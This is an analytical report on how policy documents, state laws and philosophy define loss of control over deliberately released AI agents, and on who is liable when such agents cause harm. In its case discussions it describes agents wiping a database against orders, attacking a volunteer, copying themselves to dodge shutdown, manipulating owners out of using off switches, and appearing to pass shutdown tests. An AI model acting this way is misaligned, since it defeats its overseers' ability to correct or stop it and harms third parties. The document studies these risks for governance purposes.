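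The condition about recovery is looser, because it includes cases where regaining control is possible but "extremely costly". An agent that a cloud company could remove only by shutting down a whole data centre would presumably meet this condition. The previous edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, noted that this left it unclear whether a difficult and costly recovery counted.

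Neither condition mentions harm or anyone's intentions, so the definition can include a deliberate release. The Safety Report says that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, but that it is very uncertain how many people would want to do this and whether they could direct future systems this way.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and treats it as covering only catastrophic or existential risks. This limit is sensible for planning emergency responses, but the definition's wording doesn't require it. An agent that only posted about lighthouses would meet the definition if nobody could ever stop it. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that cases in which people can never regain control will vary in severity.

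The Safety Report focuses on "active" loss of control and distinguishes it from "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI so much that human control weakens. A single agent that its owner has neglected fits neither category well, since it isn't resisting anyone and society doesn't depend on it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that loss of control could occur through "deliberate decisions by humans to release highly agentic AI systems". It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. However, its definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, so releasing an agent does not by itself count as loss of control. According to the paper, current AI systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

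### Losing the ability to direct or shut down

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its chairs. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...", as quoted by Stix and colleagues.

Shutting down a model corresponds to the power to stop an agent, and directing or modifying it corresponds roughly to the power to change its instructions. The definition leaves out the powers to veto and to take back money and accounts. An agent that alone held its wallet key would therefore not count as a loss of control for that reason, as long as people could still direct it and shut it down.

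The word "or" in the Code's definition is ambiguous. Someone who has lost the ability to read or write can do neither, and if the definition is read the same way, humans must lose all three abilities it lists. Stix and colleagues instead treat the loss of any one as enough. They give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told not to change anything. Its user could not reliably direct it, although regaining control was simple. On their reading, AI products already on the market could meet the Code's definition, but not the Safety Report's.

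The broad reading suits a company trying to notice problems early, which is what the Code is for. If it were used as a general definition, many ordinary software failures would count as losses of control.

The Code also refers to a model and not to an agent. Read literally, it would cover every model with published weights, even if nobody had built an agent with it. The Code applies to released agents only if one reads "model" as the particular agent.

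### Evading a developer or user

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the developers of very large AI models to report serious incidents and, if their revenue is high enough, to publish safety plans. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive entry, contains three passages that bear on released agents:

- A "catastrophic risk" can arise from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".
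- It can also arise from a cyberattack, or from what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- A "critical safety incident", which the developer must report, includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person. The law does not define "loss of control", so a developer has to interpret the term before deciding whether to report.

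The law's passage about oversight best fits cases where an owner could control an agent but doesn't, because it depends on whether anyone supervised the model and makes no exception for owners who could have intervened. If an unattended agent stole a billion dollars, it would not matter that its owner had a working off switch. However, the law classes this as a catastrophic risk and uses the term "loss of control" only in the passage about death and injury.

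Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version of New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewritten text repeats all three Californian passages almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

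In the version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, "safety incidents" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The behaviour also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm". An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages.

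The test based on the user's request, which the 2026 rewrite removed, works for an agent with a bounded task. If someone asks for a restaurant booking and the agent sells their car, it has clearly gone beyond the request. But a user who tells an agent to gain followers has arguably requested anything that gains followers. The more open-ended the goal, the fewer actions fall outside it, so the test would have worked worst for released agents.

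Illinois followed the other two states with Senate Bill 315. The version published by the Illinois General Assembly also lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control very broadly. Stix and colleagues quote its list of qualifying behaviour, which includes an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" or "operates beyond the scope intended" by them. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh could qualify, because the agent's operator says they did not order it. Even ChaosGPT might qualify, since it obeyed its programmer but arguably broke the rules of OpenAI, which designed the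 model. The list ends with behaviour that is unpredictable "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it is unclear whether the harm condition applies to the whole list or only to that last item. If it applies only to the last item, a chatbot ignoring a request to be brief would count as a loss of control.

### How much harm, and for how long

Stix and colleagues do not try to draw one line between control and its loss. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Twelve of these were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

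- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are "maximally severe and permanent", such as human extinction.

The degrees depend on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

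They measure both severity and persistence by economic damage, and for each scenario they use the same estimate for both. If *D* is the damage in dollars, the score on either scale is

100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion of damage, and a score of 62 to $1.4 billion. Using the same score for severity and persistence is reasonable for disasters such as power cuts, which usually cost more the longer they last, but it works badly for released agents. An agent that nobody could ever stop, but that did only $1 million of damage in total, would score 41 for both, even though it would be about as persistent as an agent can be. Stix and colleagues accept that damage is an imperfect measure and that severity and persistence are not always equivalent.

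Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, also describes a "state of vulnerability" that comes before loss of control. In this state, an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability for a single failure to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. People can intentionally create this state by giving the system broad permissions.

Releasing a very capable agent seems to create such a state. Loss of control would follow only if the agent then malfunctioned or turned out to be misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways people did not intend. That sequence fits an experiment that goes wrong better than it fits a competent version of ChaosGPT, which could do enormous damage while working exactly as its programmer intended.

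### Failed oversight and missing limits

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, resulting in "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

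This wording can also cover an owner who has a working off switch but never checks on the agent, because oversight that nobody carries out doesn't constrain an agent. Oddly, the word "unintended" means that a careless owner whose agent shut down a power grid would have lost control of the agent, while someone who released the same one in order to shut down the grid would not have.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as models "diverging from authorized constraints" so far that a human operator can no longer prevent undesired outcomes. If a releaser authorizes everything, the agent has no constraints to diverge from. Read literally, the definition would therefore never apply to the most reckless releases, unless the model provider's rules also count as authorized constraints. The top level of the severity scale in the institute's *AI Loss of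 Control Risk* avoids this problem because it requires that "corrective measures" be ineffective, which doesn't depend on what the releaser allowed.

### The wording applied to five cases

The table below covers ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal and the matplotlib agent MJ Rathbun. It also covers an agent like TEE_HEE, whose makers gave up control of its accounts but could still switch off its machine, and a hypothetical agent capable enough to survive every attempt to stop it.

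The table counts the agent as the "model" in the EU Code. It also counts every underlying model as large enough to fall under the state laws, which is doubtful for the older models.

| Case | Safety Report 2026 | EU Code | California and New York laws | New York's 2025 wording (repealed) | Apollo's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | No | No | No | No | Below deviation |
| Truth Terminal | No | No | No | No | Below deviation |
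| MJ Rathbun | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Deviation |
| Accounts surrendered, off switch works | No | Disputed | No | No | Deviation, if it does harm |
| Capable agent that nobody can stop | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

ChaosGPT meets none of the definitions because its programmer could stop it by pressing two keys, it followed its instructions, and it hurt nobody. Truth Terminal comes close to one legal threshold, $1 billion in lost property, because the GOAT coin's market value fell by nearly that much. But Andy Ayrey had approved the endorsement of the coin, so the model had not evaded anyone. New York's law also excludes falls in the value of equity, though a memecoin may not count as equity.

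**MJ Rathbun under the EU Code.** The operator could shut the agent down, so the Code covers this case only if losing any one of the three abilities is enough. Even then, the fact that the operator didn't direct the agent on the night of the attack does not show that they couldn't. The better argument for coverage is that the operator could not rely on their own instructions to direct the agent if it had added the combative lines to its personality file itself. There is no good evidence that it did, so the Code probably does not cover this case.

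MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for blog posts but says they did not ask for the one attacking a volunteer. Under New York's repealed wording, the attack would have been "at the request of a user" if asking for a blog counts as asking for each post on it. A court might never have needed to decide this, because the wording also required evidence of a risk to a hundred lives, and an insulting post about a volunteer is poor evidence of that.

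**Surrendered accounts under the EU Code.** Suppose the makers have also locked themselves out of the agent's instructions. They can no longer direct or modify it, but they can still shut it down. Under the Code, this is a loss of control if losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if humans must lose all three. The Safety Report avoids this problem, since someone who can turn off the machine still has some control. The Code's wording fits the case poorly on either reading because it doesn't account for how useful the remaining ability is. If an agent is about to do something terrible, being able to shut it down is much more useful than being able to edit its instructions.

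The "evading" passage in the state laws could miss an agent that nobody can stop, which most people would regard as the clearest example of loss of control. Such an agent would probably run on a downloaded copy of a model. If the developer had published the weights, it never controlled that copy, so the agent had no developer control to evade. The releaser may also have told the agent to resist shutdown, in which case it is hardly evading its user either.

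The passage about death and injury is more likely to apply, because the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" surely includes an agent that nobody can stop. But that passage would apply only after someone was killed or injured. The passage on unsupervised attacks and crimes could cover the agent before then, as a risk, if the possible damage was large enough.

**The unstoppable agent under New York's repealed wording.** An agent whose user told it to survive and spread would be acting on request when it did so. The 2025 text could still have covered it under another clause, which counted "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident. That clause would apply if the agent's off switch failed, but perhaps not if the agent never had one.

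Under Apollo's taxonomy, an unstoppable agent that caused billions of dollars in damage would be a case of bounded loss of control, or strict loss of control if it caused human extinction. An unstoppable agent that did little damage would fit none of the categories, because bounded loss of control requires more damage and deviation requires an agent that is easier to contain. The Safety Report has no such gap because its definition depends on whether people can regain control and does not mention damage.

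### Rules for developers and the private releaser

The state laws place almost all their duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A private releaser who rents access to such a model, or downloads it, has not trained it. Fine-tuning it on a small collection of text, as Ayrey did with Llama, would not make the releaser a frontier developer. The computing from the original training counts toward the model's total, but a frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves.

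The law can still cover the agent even though it does not cover the releaser. California requires developers to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of" their frontier models, regardless of who was running the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. If someone released an agent that ran on a company's frontier model and the agent injured a person, the company might have to report the incident, but this law would not require the releaser to report it.

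Incident reporting works best when the developer also runs the model and can see how customers use it. A developer that has published its weights may never learn of an incident, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when it does. Official reports are therefore least likely to include the most independent agents.

California's law leaves out private releasers mostly because of its purpose. The legislature wrote that it wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It also recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and require further legislation. Very few companies can train a frontier model, and they know a great deal about the models they train, so it makes sense to require reports from them. A hobbyist with a rented server has less to disclose and would be much harder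 to find. Whether the hobbyist should pay for damage the agent causes is a matter for other areas of law.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code also helps companies assess the risks of their models, which is a reason to use a wide definition that covers early warning signs. A company using such a definition may waste some time investigating minor failures, but a newspaper that used it to announce that humans had lost control of an AI could badly mislead its readers.

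The state laws do not define loss of control, which is a defect even for their own purposes. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and New York's new AI office must do so from 2028. One developer might report an injury caused by an agent that its owner had abandoned, while another might not report a similar injury because it decides that the owner never lost control. The totals would then partly reflect how companies interpret the phrase.

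New York could address this through its AI office, which can make rules to implement the act and must include any changes to the law that it recommends in its annual reports. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has also said that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). That would make the ability to stop an agent a legal requirement, though it is hard to see how a developer could guarantee it for weights that anyone can download and alter.

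California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, but it is not required to review "loss of control".

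## Whether control can be lost when nobody means to use it

The new state laws leave each company to decide what "loss of control" means. When someone has released an agent on purpose, there is a short argument that no loss has occurred:

1. Losing control of a system means failing to get one's way with it.
2. A releaser who wants an agent to run free gets their way when it does.
3. So the releaser has lost nothing.

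People then tend to add that nobody has lost control, but this relies on two doubtful premises: that the releaser was the one in charge, and that letting go of something on purpose isn't losing it. The argument is appealing because a child who lets go of a balloon by accident has lost it, while a couple who release one at their wedding have not. But even if the releaser hasn't lost control, other people may have.

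### Getting one's way

The best case for the first premise comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, commanding other things matters only as a means to one's goals. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, for example, still goes hungry. A releaser who wanted the agent to be free has achieved that goal, and so seems to meet the definition easily.

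The full definition makes it harder to say that the releaser is in control, because it excludes goals that are "a foregone conclusion". People want the sun to rise, and it does, but they don't control the sunrise, because it would happen whatever they did. The releaser did control the agent's start, since that took some work. But once the agent runs by itself, the releaser achieves the goal "let it run" by doing nothing.

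A defender of the argument could reply that doing nothing is sometimes a choice. If the releaser could stop the agent at any moment and decides not to, the agent keeps running because of that decision. This is right, but a defender who says it gives up the first premise. The releaser's inaction counts as a choice only because they can stop the agent, so their control depends on that ability and not just on whether they are pleased with what happens.

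### An ability that nobody uses

People have many abilities that they are not using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares them to the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even if it never breaks. In the simplest philosophical theory, someone who would succeed at something if they tried has the ability to do it. By this theory, someone has the power to stop a released agent if it would stop when they tried to stop it. They can have this power for years without using it, and they can lose it without noticing.

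Suppose two owners each have an off switch for their agent and never press it. In March, the cable to one switch breaks. Both owners are still getting what they want from their agents, so on the first premise they are equally in control. But if both agents become harmful in December, only the owner with the working switch can shut theirs down. It would be odd to say that the other owner lost control in December, because that owner's switch had not worked since March.

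*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) describes a driver who turns right in a car with a hidden fault that would have sent it right even if the driver had tried to turn left. According to Fischer, the driver has "guidance control", because they do steer the car to the right, but lacks "regulative control", the power to make it go somewhere else. An owner who never looks at an agent is in roughly the opposite position, because they don't guide its posts but could stop them as long as the switch works.

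Fischer also discusses what people control when they fail to act, which is closer to a releaser's situation. In one case, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. In another, from the philosopher Alison McIntyre, a forest ranger lets a fire spread. The ranger believes that lighting a second fire in its path would have stopped it, but the fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. John and the ranger control whether they try, but not whether the child drowns or the forest burns.

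The owner with the chewed cable is like the ranger. They control whether they press the switch, but the agent will run either way. The other owner's agent runs only as long as that owner leaves the switch alone, so on Fischer's account they can have guidance control over leaving the agent on, even if they never touch the switch.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also provides the basis for a good reply. It distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and counts only what it will do toward control. A heater may be powerful enough to keep a room warm in a blizzard, but it won't do so if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a switch doesn't protect anyone if its owner would never press it, whatever the agent did.

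That is a fair objection to treating every unpressed switch as control. But it concerns what the owner would do if something went wrong, which may be very different from what they have done so far. A hobbyist who has ignored a harmless agent for a year might stop it within minutes of hearing that it was threatening people. If the owner would refuse even then, someone else who got hold of the switch could still use it.

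### Switches that fail when someone reaches for them

The test of whether an agent would stop if someone tried to stop it has known problems. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of a person with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take a sweet if they chose to, but they cannot bring themselves to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that they are able to take one.

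An owner could be in the same position if they had grown too fond of an agent to switch it off, even though the switch worked and anyone else could press it. The problem is worse if the agent caused the attachment. A sufficiently persuasive agent could leave every switch intact and talk everyone with access out of using them. The agent would then keep running, as they all wanted.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control gives one reason to deny that these people are in control. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), they hold that guidance control must come from a person's own way of making decisions, which must also respond to reasons. Decisions produced by brainwashing or psychological manipulation are standard examples that do not meet this condition. If an agent has manipulated its owner, the owner's satisfaction is poor evidence of control. It may be hard to tell manipulation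 from ordinary charm, but the difference is irrelevant if control is judged only by whether people get their way.

Other problems come from the agent or its surroundings. Philosophers call something a "fink" if it removes a power just as the power is about to take effect, as when a glass would turn to steel if anyone were about to strike it. An agent would be a fink for its owner's power to shut it down if it copied itself to another machine whenever the owner logged in to do so, even though the shutdown would work at any other time.

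A "mask" leaves the power in place but blocks its effect, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Many servers automatically restart a program that stops. This would mask the owner's power to stop an agent until the owner changed the setting.

Some philosophers think that a person keeps an ability even when a fink or mask would prevent them from using it. Randolph Clarke disagrees, at least about the ordinary meaning of being able to do something. He argues that if an obstacle would stop a person from succeeding, and they can't control whether it is there, it is not up to them whether they use the ability. Clarke's view suits released agents better, because people need to know whether the agent would stop. A restart setting is only a nuisance because the owner can change it, but the owner may have no way to prevent the agent from copying itself.

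A single failed attempt to control an agent does not prove that control has been lost. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to putt. The philosopher Romy Jaster therefore argues that having an ability means succeeding in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which a person intends to act. An owner who mistypes a stop command and sees the agent carry on should try again before concluding that they have lost control.

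It also matters how soon the owner needs to succeed. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it now. Similarly, an owner on a long flight without internet access may have the general ability to get the agent back but lacks the specific ability to do it during the flight. The owner needs the specific ability if the agent is about to publish a libel, but a few hours offline don't affect whether anyone can ever get the agent back.

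### A password at the bottom of the sea

The second premise, that the releaser gets their way, may only be true for a while. Suppose a releaser saves the only password to an agent on a memory stick and throws the stick off a ferry. After that, nobody can stop the agent, and at first this is what the releaser wanted. A month later, the agent starts harassing the releaser's former colleagues, and the releaser wants to stop it but can't.

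It makes more sense to say that the releaser lost control on the ferry, and did not mind until the second month, than to say that they lost it when they stopped getting their way. Their access to the agent was the same in the second month as before, and only their wishes had changed. If losing control meant failing to get one's way, they could also regain it just by deciding that they liked the harassment.

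*Reframing AI Loss of Control* supports this answer, though it also gives the best version of the first premise. A person in control must be able to change their goals as well as set them. A tourist who hits heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road or book a later flight, but one who cannot change the plan may lose the whole holiday. The releaser on the ferry achieved one goal by making it impossible to act on a different one.

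The best reply is that some people want to limit their own later choices. Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to corrupt his judgement, so he had his crew bind him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. If a releaser expects to be tempted to meddle, an agent that ignores their later orders is doing what they wanted, and it isn't obvious why their later wish should count for more than their earlier one.

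This reply works for releases like TEE_HEE's, whose makers gave up its accounts for only a week and kept an off switch. Ulysses also had a crew who could steer the ship and would untie him once the danger had passed. The person on the ferry has no such help and no date for getting the password back. They are betting that they will never have a good reason to change their mind, which is risky when the software has an open-ended goal.

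Approving in advance of whatever the agent does is no substitute for being able to steer it. Uuk and colleagues use a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four kinds of control:

- Explicit control: the system follows direct orders literally.
- Implicit control: it interprets orders with common sense.
- Intention-based control: it works out what people probably want and does that.
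- Delegated control: it acts without orders, on its own view of what people would approve of.

Further down the list, the system is less likely to do harm by taking an order too literally, but people have less say over what it does. Uuk and colleagues present the argument that delegating decisions completely would lead to a loss of control, because the system would no longer follow human commands or intentions. A releaser who trusted an agent this much would still have no way to correct it if it misjudged what they would approve of. Uuk and colleagues exclude delegated control from their review of the evidence because it raises separate safety problems, so the review can't be used to determine how often such trust would turn out badly.

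### People who did not agree to the release

Even if both premises were true, they would only show that the releaser had lost nothing. A zookeeper who deliberately frees a tiger may get what they wanted, but the zoo still loses control of the tiger. Model providers, hosting companies and platforms can lose control of an agent in the same way.

The neighbours, by contrast, never had any power over the tiger. Likewise, Scott Shambaugh could not lose control of MJ Rathbun, because he never had it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* would still allow that an agent can take away some of a person's control over their own life, by damaging their reputation or swamping them with messages. This is a real harm, but burglars and bad weather can also reduce a person's control over their life. Losing control *of* an agent is different from losing control of something else *because of* an agent, and anyone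 who claims that "humans have lost control" should make clear which they mean.

People can also give control away willingly and end up with a result that none of them wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI system seizing power. It notes that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replace people in these roles, that reason to serve people disappears.

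Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less, much as some oil states do now. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from AI can spend their profits lobbying for more of it. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even though each AI system did what its user asked.

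This is a serious objection to inferring control from consent. Everyone in the story gets their way in each decision, but they lose the ability to change course. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might stay rich while their influence shrinks. Someone who receives everything they want from a system they cannot influence is well looked after but not in control.

Governments could step in, for example by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, people may keep enough economic and political influence to correct their mistakes.

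The theory applies only loosely to a single released agent. In the theory, competition pushes people to give up control, but a hobbyist who releases an agent for fun would lose nothing by keeping the password. One agent that posts about lighthouses also has no noticeable effect on anyone's power over the economy. The theory fits better when companies release thousands of agents because their rivals do, since those releases may be harmful together even if each one is harmless.

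### Two questions for sorting cases

The cases so far differ in whether anyone wants to intervene and in whether an attempt would succeed:

| | An attempt would succeed | An attempt would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody wants to intervene** | Unused control | Surrendered control, if someone knowingly gave up the power; otherwise, a loss that nobody has noticed |
| **Somebody wants to intervene** | Control in use, once they act | Defeated control, once they try and the agent's behaviour or situation makes them fail |

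If control means getting one's way, people have lost it only in the bottom right cell, but if control is an ability, they have lost it in the whole right-hand column. The dispute about deliberate release is mostly about the top right cell, where the agent is beyond reach and nobody minds yet.

An agent can move between cells without changing its behaviour. In the memory stick case, the agent started in the top right cell and moved to the bottom right when the releaser regretted the release and tried to stop it. If a diver found the stick, the agent would move to the left-hand column, even though the person able to stop it would be a stranger.

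The table also needs a separate answer for each person and each power. TEE_HEE's makers had surrendered control of its accounts but had not used their power to switch it off, so they were in both cells of the top row at once. In Lehrer's example, a persuasive agent has talked everyone out of pressing a working switch. This case belongs in the top left cell, but calling it unused control would make the situation sound much safer than it is.

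The top right cell also contains cases in which nobody gave anything up. Suppose an owner dies without telling anyone about their agent, which would have obeyed any order sent from their account. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats death as the most complete way to lose control, since a dead person can set no goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the dispositions of objects from the abilities of people. In those terms, the agent is unchanged and still has the disposition to obey, just as a glass in an empty house is still fragile, but nobody has the ability to give it an order.

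Whether anyone can still stop the agent depends on where the password is. If it is in a notebook in the owner's desk, a relative who finds it can stop the agent, so the power still exists but its new holder doesn't know about it. If the owner had only memorized it, that power was lost when the owner died. This loss is neither surrendered control, because the owner did not choose it, nor defeated control, because nobody has tried to stop the agent. The hosting company might still wipe the server when the bills go unpaid, ending the agent without anyone knowing what it was.

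### Meaningful human control

A working off switch is a low standard for some purposes. In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control", which is supposed to require more than a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions for it, which they developed from the idea of guidance control:

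- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the reasons or facts were different, so good behaviour alone does not establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. A released agent could have a similar fault. It might be polite because the people who reply to it are polite, rather than because its owner wants it to be. The owner would have no reason to worry until ruder people began replying.

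Neither condition requires constant supervision. People can be far from a system, and can design its surroundings so that it rarely meets a hard case, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. An agent that could only post captions for approved photographs of lighthouses might be under meaningful human control even while its owner slept.

MJ Rathbun probably was not under human control, even though its operator could apparently have shut it down. The operator had given the agent no effective way to take account of the reasons against publicly attacking a volunteer, and probably did not understand what it might do. Truth Terminal comes closer to being under human control, because Andy Ayrey reviewed its drafts.

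The tracing condition can also fail when several people each have only part of the required understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. A model provider and a releaser could split knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

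A harder question is whose reasons the agent has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. Their example is a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. By the same reasoning, a more capable ChaosGPT could be under meaningful human control if it responded to the reasons of a malicious programmer who knew what it could do.

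*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view of control, which requires a system to track the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that motivate the person in charge. The paper also notes that a system can track nearby reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. An agent might follow every instruction from its user and still ignore the interests of everyone else it affects. On the stricter view, a releaser's wish for the agent to run free does little to establish control, because it is only a fact about what motivates the releaser.

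Meaningful human control is a good standard for deciding whether someone should release an agent, but an awkward test of whether they have lost control of it. Many released agents would fail the test from the start, so by this standard the people who released them never had control to lose. The standard also depends on moral judgements about which reasons are relevant, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, so two people could agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it was under control. Whether an attempt to stop the agent would succeed is a narrower, factual question.

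### One agent, three dates

Suppose the hobbyist with the lighthouse agent starts it in March, hoping that it will go its own way. In June, it uses donated coins to rent a second machine and puts a copy of itself there, which nobody notices. In September, it begins insulting retired lighthouse keepers. The hobbyist deletes the original server, and the insults continue. The table shows whether the hobbyist is in control of the agent on each date:

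| View of control | March: the off switch works | June: a hidden copy makes it useless | September: the hobbyist tries it and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting one's way | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being able to stop the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Meaningful human control | Doubtful | No | No |

The theory of gradual disempowerment does not settle whether control over one agent of this size has been lost. The other views agree that control has been lost by September, when it is too late to protect the lighthouse keepers. They disagree about whether it was already lost in June, when the hobbyist could still have asked the second hosting company for help before the agent did any harm. A practical reason to prefer the view that control is an ability is that it places the loss in June, when people who detect it still have three months to act.

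Even if nobody means to use their control over an agent, someone has to detect that it has been lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, but a releaser who wants an agent to run free has little motive to demonstrate that it is. The direct way to find out whether the agent's off switch works is to use it, but that interrupts the experiment, and until someone does, a broken switch looks the same as a working one.

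Even a successful test is limited evidence, because an ability depends on what would happen across many situations and a test covers only one. A switch that fails one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row, and a 4 percent chance of passing thirty. Those figures assume that the tests resemble a real emergency. An agent might accept a brief pause its owner had announced in its instructions, but copy itself elsewhere if it found signs of a permanent shutdown.

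It is at least as hard to prove that a releaser has given up control. The person on the ferry can film the memory stick sinking, but the film cannot rule out a second stick in a drawer at home. They might have forgotten about the second stick, and so sincerely but wrongly believe that the agent is beyond their reach.

A shutdown test can also appear to succeed when it has failed. If the hobbyist had shut down the original server for an hour in August, the account might have gone quiet only because the copy posted once a day. The hobbyist would then have restarted the agent, believing that the switch worked.

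## Responsibility for an agent that nobody is steering

A hobbyist whose off switch has failed without their knowledge no longer controls the lighthouse agent, but may still be responsible for what it does. Someone who drops a brick from a motorway bridge can't steer it after letting go, and nobody thinks that excuses them. A releaser may likewise have to answer for starting an agent, writing reckless instructions or throwing away the password, even if they can no longer stop it.

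A company can also have control over an agent without being responsible for it. The hosting company could wipe the agent's server at any time, but it is hard to blame the company for the agent's posts if it has never heard of the agent. Whoever could stop an agent is therefore not necessarily the one who should pay for the damage.

### Four routes to the releaser

A person harmed by a released agent could sue the releaser on four main grounds. The details vary by country, and most of what follows describes American law.

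To prove intent, the claimant has to show that the releaser wanted the harm or knew it was practically certain to happen. If a more capable ChaosGPT hurt someone, its list of goals would be strong evidence of intent. An instruction to gain followers would be very weak evidence, because it doesn't suggest that the releaser wished anyone harm.

**Negligence.** In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property, a rule the California Senate Judiciary Committee restates in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The claimant has to prove that the releaser owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. For a released agent, most of the argument would be about what a careful person would have done, such as reading complaints or requiring approval for posts about named people.

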